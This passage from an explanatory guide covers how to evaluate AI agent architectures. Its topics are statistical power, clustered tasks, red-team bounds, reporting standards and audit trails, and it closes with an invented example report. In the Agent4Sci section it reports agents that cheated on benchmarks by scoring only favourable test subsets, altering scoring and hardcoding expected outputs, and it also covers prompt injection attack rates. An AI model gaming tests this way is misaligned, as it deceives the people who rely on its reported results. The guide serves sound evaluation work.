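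| Use of the suite | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests by the developers | The new version still completes these tasks | The agent is better than a competitor's |
| Development tests by the developers | This revision probably helped | The gain will be as large on new work |
| Developers' own test in a field with no public one | The architecture had this lead on these tasks, against this baseline | Other people's tests in the field would show the same lead |
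| Sealed tasks by separate authors, with a registered analysis | The lead was not the best of many tries | The choice of domains and baselines was fair |
| Exchanged suites or several outside evaluators | The lead does not depend on one team's design | The lead will hold in fields that nobody tested |

The company could use all five as its product matures. It would run the regression tests every night and the development tests with every major revision, and pay for the sealed test only when it has a version it is willing to be judged on. If it quotes a number in its brochure, customers need to know which test produced it.

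## How many domains, tasks and runs are enough

Even with a neutral evaluator and sealed tasks, a five-point lead could be due to chance. Repeating the test makes that less likely, but the company has to decide whether to add runs, tasks or domains.

### What another run, task or domain adds

Running the same task more times reduces the effect of chance on its average score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's highest and lowest scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero did not remove these differences.

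Luck matters even more on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A customer with one recurring job may need that many runs, but the results would not be evidence about any other job.

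When the goal is an average over many tasks, repeating each task soon adds little precision. Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks were chosen for the test.

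Testing more tasks within a domain reduces that remaining luck. The same problem arises in testing people, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, review research showing that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. But no number of customs tasks can show whether planning and checking would help in veterinary medicine, so a claim about new domains can only be supported by testing more domains.

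### Comparing architectures on the same tasks

In a paired comparison, both architectures attempt the same tasks, and the analyst averages the differences between their scores on each task. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of the effect of its difficulty cancels out.

In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program games, pairing cut the smallest lead that could be detected 80% of the time by about half, from 18.3 points to 9.2, for a typical pair of models on 84 tasks. Without pairing, halving the detectable lead normally takes four times as many tasks, which here would mean about 250 more.

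Pairing helps less when different tasks are hard for different agents. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference (the typical size of its random error) only from about 1.6 points to 1.3.

### Why tasks from one domain overlap

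The company's 30 customs tasks share a tariff, a search tool and a grader. If the final check applies one rule incorrectly, the agent may fail several tasks for the same reason. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and treating its members as independent usually makes a confidence interval too narrow. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled when he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

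The design effect measures this loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per cluster, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on maths problems generated from templates, where ρ was about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws, the score's standard deviation was 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 with 100 templates.

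Software tasks from the same project overlapped much less, with ρ at about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 drawn at random. Both figures are for a single system's score. The overlap is probably smaller when measuring a system's lead over a baseline, because a hard domain lowers both scores.

A common correction is to resample whole clusters and see how much the average changes, but this fails when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals made this way contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project. Intervals widened using an estimate of ρ from other data contained it 93% to 98% of the time. With five held-out domains, the company should therefore look for earlier results showing how much such leads vary between domains.

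### Two intervals from the same results

The invented leads in the held-out domains were +12, +9, +1, −4 and +7 points, with a mean of 5.0. The company can calculate a 95% confidence interval for this mean in two ways. Each method is supposed to produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

| | Treating the 150 tasks as the sample | Treating the five domains as the sample |
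|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 30 points between task differences (invented) | 6.4 points between domain leads |
| Standard error | 30/√150 = 2.4 | 6.4/√5 = 2.9 |
| Multiplier | 1.96 | 2.78 |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 9.8 | −3.0 to 13.0 |
| What it covers | New tasks in these five domains | New domains like these five |

To get the 6.4, the analyst subtracts the mean from each lead, which leaves 7, 4, −4, −9 and 2. Their squares add up to 166. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of domains, gives a variance of 41.5, and its square root is 6.4.

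Much of the widening comes from having only five domains. The standard error rises by about 18%, but its multiplier rises by 42%, because five results give a poor estimate of how much domains vary. With ten domains, the multiplier would be 2.26.

The leads may differ less than they appear to. With 30 tasks in a domain, luck in the choice of tasks gives each lead a standard error of 30/√30 = 5.5 points, or a variance of 30. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 41.5 leaves 11.5, which suggests that the true leads have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Five domains are too few to estimate this well, so the true figure could be zero or much larger.

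The task standard deviation of 30 may also be too low. If each architecture attempts each task once, the difference on a task can only be −100, 0 or 100 points, and a standard deviation of 30 means their results differ on only about 9% of tasks. If they differed on 30% of tasks, the standard deviation would be about 55, and the task-based interval would run from −3.7 to 13.7. The company can estimate the standard deviation from its development tasks, or reduce it by averaging several runs per task.

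NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider set. The company has to make this distinction for domains as well as tasks.

Both intervals include five points, so the company's claim remains undecided. The task-based interval starts just above zero, which is some evidence that planning and checking help in these five fields. The domain-based interval includes zero, so the company cannot conclude that they would help in a sixth.

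The domain-based interval also assumes that the five domains resemble a random sample of the fields the claim covers. No formula can correct for a company choosing fields with tidy documents. If an outsider drew the domains at random from a published list, the result applies to the fields on that list. The statistical model has to let the lead vary between domains. The one Mandujano Reyes recommends allows some subjects to be harder than others but assumes that each tested model's advantage is the same in every subject, so its intervals would be too narrow for a claim about new domains.

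### Error bars for small tests

Miller's usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on the theorem is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it even less often.

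The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when every result is the same. If an agent completes all 30 customs tasks, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single success rate, runs from 89% to 100%.

For paired or clustered results, the researchers recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a stated assumption about which scores are plausible. These methods had an advantage in the main simulations because the simulated data followed the same assumptions. When the researchers changed the data to violate those assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

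Software now makes much of this routine. *evalci* (2026) is a library for paired and clustered comparisons, and HiBayES, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a Bayesian framework for runs nested in tasks and tasks nested in domains. Official guidance is less specific. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to balance the numbers of tasks and runs against their budget, and notes that more varied tasks support broader conclusions.

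### When no attack succeeds

Suppose 60 independent attack attempts all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 attempts without a success. The same formula gives about 3,000 for a 0.1% rate.

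By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a 3% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 53% chance of at least one success over 25 independent attempts, so success rates based on different numbers of attempts are not comparable. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt is like comparing two-year survival in one group of patients with three-year survival in another.

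These limits depend on how many results are independent. Under the search rule described earlier, the company makes 250 final attempts, five on each of 50 cases. If all of them fail and are independent, the limit is 1.2%. If repeated attempts on the same case always have the same result, only 50 are independent, and the limit rises to 5.8%. The evidence about new domains is much weaker. If each domain is either vulnerable or safe, finding five safe domains is still compatible with 45% of all domains being vulnerable.

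Results from a worst-case search need to be reported differently, because the attacker discards failed attempts and keeps improving the rest, so the attempts are not a random sample. If the searches break 12 of the 50 cases, the company can report that at least 12 were breakable and state the search budget. If the cases are independent, it can also estimate that the same search would break 14% to 37% of similar new cases.

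A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence that an agent is acceptable when the search breaks unsafe agents much more often than acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a method breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable system. The company could test its search on a deliberately weakened agent before relying on a failed search.

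*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of 100 to 1,000 queries is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to untested queries. This can reveal a risk that an average would miss, but it doesn't cover an attacker who writes new kinds of queries.

### Many comparisons

Testing two architectures in eight domains under four conditions gives 32 comparisons. If the architectures were equally good everywhere and the comparisons were independent, testing each comparison at the usual 5% level would give an 81% chance (1 − 0.95^32) of finding at least one false difference.

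Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. In 19% of trials, at least one of the six comparisons showed a false difference. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowered this rate to 4.2%. Holm's correction applies the same strict threshold to the strongest result, relaxes it step by step for weaker ones, and stops at the first result that fails. Among the six real models, five of the 15 differences were significant without correction, and three were significant with either correction.

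The interval for the company's 12-point lead in clinical guidelines is about 0.8 to 23.2 by itself, but about −3 to 27 after a Bonferroni correction for five domains. The corrected interval includes zero, so the company shouldn't advertise clinical guidelines as a proven strength just because it had the highest of five results.

The company doesn't need this correction for its main claim, because that claim requires the lead under normal conditions, the lead under faults and the lower attack rate all to hold. Each added condition makes the claim harder to satisfy. The company would need the correction if it could choose which success to report.

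A study can give a clear overall result even when it makes many comparisons. *DeltaScience* (2026) tested agents on 65 scientific tasks with five runs each, and 45 of the 55 intervals for the difference between two agents excluded zero. If all the agents had been equally good, only about three would have done so by chance.

### The average domain or the worst one

An average lead across domains is useful to a customer who will use the agent in many fields, but a hospital cares about the results on clinical guidelines. For attacks, the result in the worst domain often matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the weakest domain.

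However, the lowest of several results is usually low partly because of bad luck. If the true lead were five points in all five domains, with a standard error of 5.5 points in each, the lowest measured lead would still average about −1.4. The −4 in archival history is therefore weak evidence that the architecture does harm there. But its interval runs from about −15 to 7, so the company can't rule out a ten-point loss either.

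Measuring the lead to within five points in every domain would take about 140 tasks per domain, or 700 in total. To estimate the average lead across new domains, the company would do better to use a few tasks from each of many domains. It has to choose between these aims before it pays anyone to write tasks.

### Planning under a fixed budget

The company should first calculate which leads it could detect. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula gives

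number of tasks = 7.85 × variance of the task differences / lead²

With a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a five-point lead takes 7.85 × 900/25, or about 283 tasks. The company's 150 tasks can reliably detect only leads of about 6.9 points or more, even within the same five domains.

Showing that the lead is at least five points takes more tasks than showing that it is above zero, because the number needed depends on how far the true lead exceeds five. If the true lead is ten points, the company again needs about 283 tasks. If it is six, the company needs more than 7,000, so lowering the target in advance would be wiser.

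A claim about new domains also needs more domains. With the variation in the example and a true lead of ten points, the company would need about 15 domains of 30 tasks each for an 80% chance of supporting its claim. With five domains, the chance is about 25%.

The table compares ways to divide a testing budget among domains, tasks and runs when the claim is about new domains. As in the earlier variance formula for reliability, random variation from each source shrinks as the test averages over more domains, tasks or runs. The figures use the variance of 11.5 between domains and 900 between task differences. Of that 900, we assume 600 is random variation between runs, a number invented for this example.

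| Domains | Tasks per domain | Runs per task | Total runs per architecture | Typical margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 150 | ±8.0 points |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 750 | ±6.3 points |
| 5 | 60 | 1 | 300 | ±6.4 points |
| 10 | 15 | 1 | 150 | ±6.0 points |
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 150 | ±5.6 points |
| 5 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | ±4.2 points |

Spreading the original 150 tasks over ten domains narrows the margin more than either doubling the number of tasks or running each task five times. The advantage would be greater if the domains varied more. If the true standard deviation between domains were 8 points instead of 3.4, ten domains of 15 tasks each would give a margin of ±8.0, while five domains would give ±9.9 even with unlimited tasks.

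Domains are also the most expensive thing to add, because each needs an expert, documents, tools and a tested grader. Hardy and colleagues found that spreading tasks over more benchmarks improved reliability, but they assumed no extra set-up cost. Another run needs only computation, so a company that already has five finished domains may do best to repeat its runs first, then save for new domains once chance variation between runs is small.

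A pilot can supply the variances for these calculations, but it may take more model calls than it saves. Qiu's maths pilot took 2,560 model calls, while a full evaluation took 1,600. But on SWE-bench Verified, published results from three earlier systems were enough to predict how much having the tasks concentrated in two projects would widen a typical new system's error. The company can keep the task-by-task results of every version it tests and use them to plan the next test.

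## What a report must contain

A customer who reads that one architecture leads another by five points needs to know how the company got that figure, but published papers often leave this out. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points for what seemed to be the same model. The scores came from different architectures, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which one to cite after an afternoon of reading.

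In an audit published in May, they examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, which give a model one question at a time. They looked for five kinds of information:

- the benchmark's version, the tasks used and the grader
- the architecture's version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment
- the model, its settings, the number of attempts and the date of the runs
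- the cost in tokens, time or money
- the number of failures of each kind, linked to tasks

Each field scored 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if the paper disclosed it. The average score was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the agents.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the architecture field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, pulls the agent average down, but their own scores give an agent average of 0.36 without that field. The cost field contributes more to the gap between the static and agent averages, and the audit scored it unevenly. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full credit for reporting training computation, while SWE-bench also reported it and got zero. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the static average to 0.59, which still leaves a wide gap.

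One auditor scored every paper in a single pass. The researchers expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores, too few to close the gap. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because twelve well-known papers can't represent the whole field, and later papers that use these benchmarks may disclose more.

Disclosure also doesn't make a result correct. A study with a broken grader could score 1 in every field, while a careful study could score 0.2 because nobody wrote the details down. The audit found omissions but no false statements, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that the program running the agent automatically save a record after every run. This took about 30 lines of code for each of two open-source agents.

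### What a reader needs, and why

The audit's fields cover only part of the company's claim, since they leave out attacks, held-out domains and the treatment of the baseline. The table lists what a reader needs to repeat or judge the whole test.

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, settings and run dates | A provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it |
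| Code and prompts of both architectures | A difference of one instruction can change the score |
| Tools | A tool that returns the answer makes an agent look better at reasoning |
| Environment image, a saved copy of the software the agent works in | A software update can break a task that used to work |
| Task sources and dates | The model may have seen older public tasks in training |
| Authors of the tasks, graders and attacks | People who know the design may write tests that suit it |
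| Tuning history of both architectures | Extra tuning could explain the lead |
| Every excluded task and run, with the reason | Removing failures raises the success rate |
| Grader error for each domain and architecture | Unequal errors can create a lead |
| Results by domain, with intervals | An average can hide a domain where the agent fails |
| Threat model | Resistance to one kind of attacker says little about another |
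| Attack budget and feedback | A short search may miss attacks that a longer one would find |
| Cost of each agent's runs | The baseline might have done as well with the same money |

A report must identify its environment image by digest, a string calculated from the image's contents. Even a small change to the image produces a different digest. Many projects instead use a tag such as "latest", which the owner can later attach to a different image. None of the eight agent papers in the audit gave a digest.

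The company should also keep complete records of all runs, even if it can't publish them. Without these, an outsider who doubts a result can't find out whether the agent, the grader or the environment caused it.

### Guidance from governments

The official guidance closest to the company's test is NIST AI 800-2, which is voluntary and apparently still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers language models and agents, and recommends practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

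In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), a finished document with a narrower scope. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the first guidance from the group, whose institutes represent nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and to keep full logs from both the tested model and any model used as a judge. For every round of tuning, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also report any sign in the logs that the model recognised the test.

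The document excludes agent tests and attack tests, the two kinds the company needs. For agents, it refers readers to several sources, including the NIST draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

Its advice on splitting data also would not be enough to support a claim about new domains. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. If the company split each domain's 30 tasks this way, the final tasks would be new, but the engineers would have tuned the agent in all eight domains. Without a held-out domain, the company could not calculate the generalisation gap.

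NIST has also published newer drafts on related subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. A November draft on attacks against AI systems (NIST, 2026), open for comment until 18 December, offers standard terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which the company could use in its threat model. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announces a draft about how much AI improves what people can do, not how well an agent works by itself. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST's latest documents use for AI.

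CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the benchmark draft, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers incidents during training and testing. The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's restrictions. It recommends contacting the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. This guidance is relevant to the company's network tasks, where agents send commands to live devices. A successful prompt injection would not count as a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction, but it would still belong in the attack results.

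Other rules are stricter but may not apply to the company. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to show that their conclusions are sound, that the results apply outside the test and that others can reproduce them. However, the code is for companies that provide models, and this company builds an architecture around somebody else's model. The agent's field may also have its own rules. Mirto and colleagues point out that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation has binding requirements for documentation and for monitoring products after sale. The company would have to meet these requirements if it sold its clinical agent as a medical device.

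### Audit trails

A report written at launch can't cover flaws that people find later. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and show how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would include a separate score for them.

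His main example is SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended after abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro, judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the sound ones could account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the best score must have come from broken tasks. OpenAI did not publish which tasks were broken, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without them.

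Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal software test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how they were checked. Readers can't tell whether the gain reflects better programming ability or a test that suits the newer model.

The company's audit trail would record the three customs tasks that the broker found faulty. The company could then report the lead on customs tasks both for all 30 tasks and for the 27 that needed no repair. But an audit trail covers only the benchmark, so the report also needs the tuning history of both architectures.

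Agent4Sci, from October 2026, is a good example of developers checking their own benchmark. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. In a pilot using the original code and data, the researchers found severe cheating on 5 of 12 tasks. Some agents reported results for only a favourable part of the test set, while others changed the scoring method or wrote the expected outputs directly into the program.

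The researchers published these failures and redesigned the test. Now the agent can't see the final test data, a second agent calculates the score, and a third looks for cheating in the records. The third agent flagged no runs. To test whether auditing agents could recognise cheating, the researchers gave agents from three model families the pilot runs in which they already knew that agents had cheated. The auditors caught every case. The researchers also had three different auditors recheck half of each agent's runs, which mattered because the usual auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the agents being tested.

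One appendix assesses Agent4Sci against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and another sets out its limitations. In the main text, the researchers decline to treat the average scores as a ranking because results vary between runs. These disclosures make the work easier to judge but don't replace an outside review. The auditors' success with known cases doesn't show that they would notice a new way of cheating.

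### Publishing a test without ruining it

Openness and test security conflict. Ghosh argues that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise and build on. But once the company publishes its customs tasks and answers, future models may train on them. Publishing attacks that worked is riskier still, because a dishonest supplier could copy one into an invoice.

The company can handle this conflict in three ways:

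| Policy | What outsiders can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Partial release: publish the methods and a sample of tasks | The wording, difficulty and grading of the sample | The sample may be better than the rest |
| Delayed release: publish everything when a new test replaces the old one | Every task, but only after customers have relied on the result | Models trained later may know the tasks, and old attacks may still work |
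| Outside verification: an evaluator holds the tasks and runs both agents | Whether someone without a stake in the result gets the same one | The evaluator may repeat a mistake in the company's design |

A partial release is more convincing if an outsider draws the sample at random, but a small sample can miss many flawed tasks. If a reviewer checked a random 20 of the 150 held-out tasks and found no flaws, up to 19 of the 150 could still be flawed, at 95% confidence.

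If the company delays releasing the tasks, readers need to know that the ones it releases are the ones it used. The company can publish a digest of the sealed files before the test. When it releases the files, anyone can calculate their digest and compare it with the one published earlier.

An outside evaluator can verify results without the tasks being released. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that process both images and text. It can't yet check a claim about customs rules or network operations, so the company would have to hire its own evaluator.

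It would do best to combine the three policies. It could publish the methods, grading rules and a random sample of tasks immediately, have an evaluator run the sealed tasks, and release those tasks when it replaces them. For attacks, it could publish the general type, success rate and search budget, and give the exact text only to the evaluator and to companies that can fix the weakness. It should withhold any text that still works against products in use, even after the agreed release date.

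### A completed report

The following report covers the company's five held-out domains. All its details are invented, including the dates and costs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered claim | With this model, planning and checking completes at least 5 points more of the held-out tasks than a plain loop, keeps that lead when tools fail, and gives attackers a lower success rate |
| Model | One model, version of 1 September 2026, medium reasoning effort; runs from 12 to 23 October |
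| Architectures | Prompts and code digests public; full code available to the evaluator |
| Tools and environment | The same tools for both; image digest public |
| Tasks | 30 per domain, written in August and September 2026 from private records and recent rules |
| Authors | Outside specialists (tasks), a security firm (attacks), engineers from another team (grading code) |
| Tuning | 20 versions of each architecture, in accounting, contract review and software repair only |
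| Exclusions | No tasks excluded; ten customs tasks rerun for both architectures after a server failure |
| Grader error | The model judge disagreed with a chemist on 1 of 30 answers and a doctor on 2 of 30, with no clear difference between architectures; a historian graded all 60 historical accounts |
| Threat model | A specialist who knows the design, can watch a purchased copy, and can edit documents and one tool description |
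| Attack budget | For each of 50 cases, two searches of up to 200 queries; 20 expert hours per architecture; five new attempts with the best attack |
| Cost | Limit of $2.00 per task; average of $1.80 for planning and checking and $1.00 for the plain loop |
| Known weaknesses | One model and five domains; the plain loop spent less; the perturbed runs combined tool faults with irrelevant documents |

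In the results, the first figure in each pair is for the planning-and-checking architecture and the second is for the plain loop.

| Domain | Tasks completed | Tasks completed when perturbed | Attack attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 52% / 40% | 46% / 34% | 22% / 46% |
| Chemistry | 62% / 53% | 56% / 47% | 20% / 44% |
| Customs rules | 58% / 57% | 52% / 51% | 26% / 44% |
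| Archival history | 46% / 50% | 28% / 44% | 24% / 46% |
| Network operations | 57% / 50% | 51% / 44% | 58% / 40% |
| Average | 55% / 50% | 46.6% / 44% | 30% / 44% |
| Difference in points | +5.0 | +2.6 | −14 |
| 95% interval for these five domains | 0.2 to 9.8 | −2.2 to 7.4 | −25 to −3 |
| 95% interval for new domains like these | −3.0 to 13.0 | −11.2 to 16.4 | −36 to 8 |

On the attacked tasks, the two architectures completed 52% and 46% of users' requests when the documents contained harmless extra text, and 40% and 36% when they contained an attack. The average lead in the development domains was 15 points, so the generalisation gap is 10 points.

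The claim as a whole is undecided. Its first two parts are undecided because their intervals include five points. Attacks succeeded less often against planning and checking in these five domains combined, but the interval for new domains includes zero.

The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the table, because many customers will read nothing else. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The invented company's evidence permits this sentence:

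> With one model, our architecture completed 55% of 150 tasks in five new fields, and a plain loop completed 50%. These results are too uncertain to confirm a five-point lead. On average, test attacks succeeded less often against our architecture than against the plain loop, but they succeeded more often in network operations.

The results do not support the claim that "Our architecture improves results in any field." The interval for new domains includes zero, and the architecture did worse than the plain loop in archival history. The company also tested only one model, and extra spending might explain part of the architecture's lead.

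The results also don't support the claim "Our architecture protects agents from prompt injection." Attacks against the architecture still succeeded in 30% of attempts overall and 58% in network operations, where the plain loop did better.
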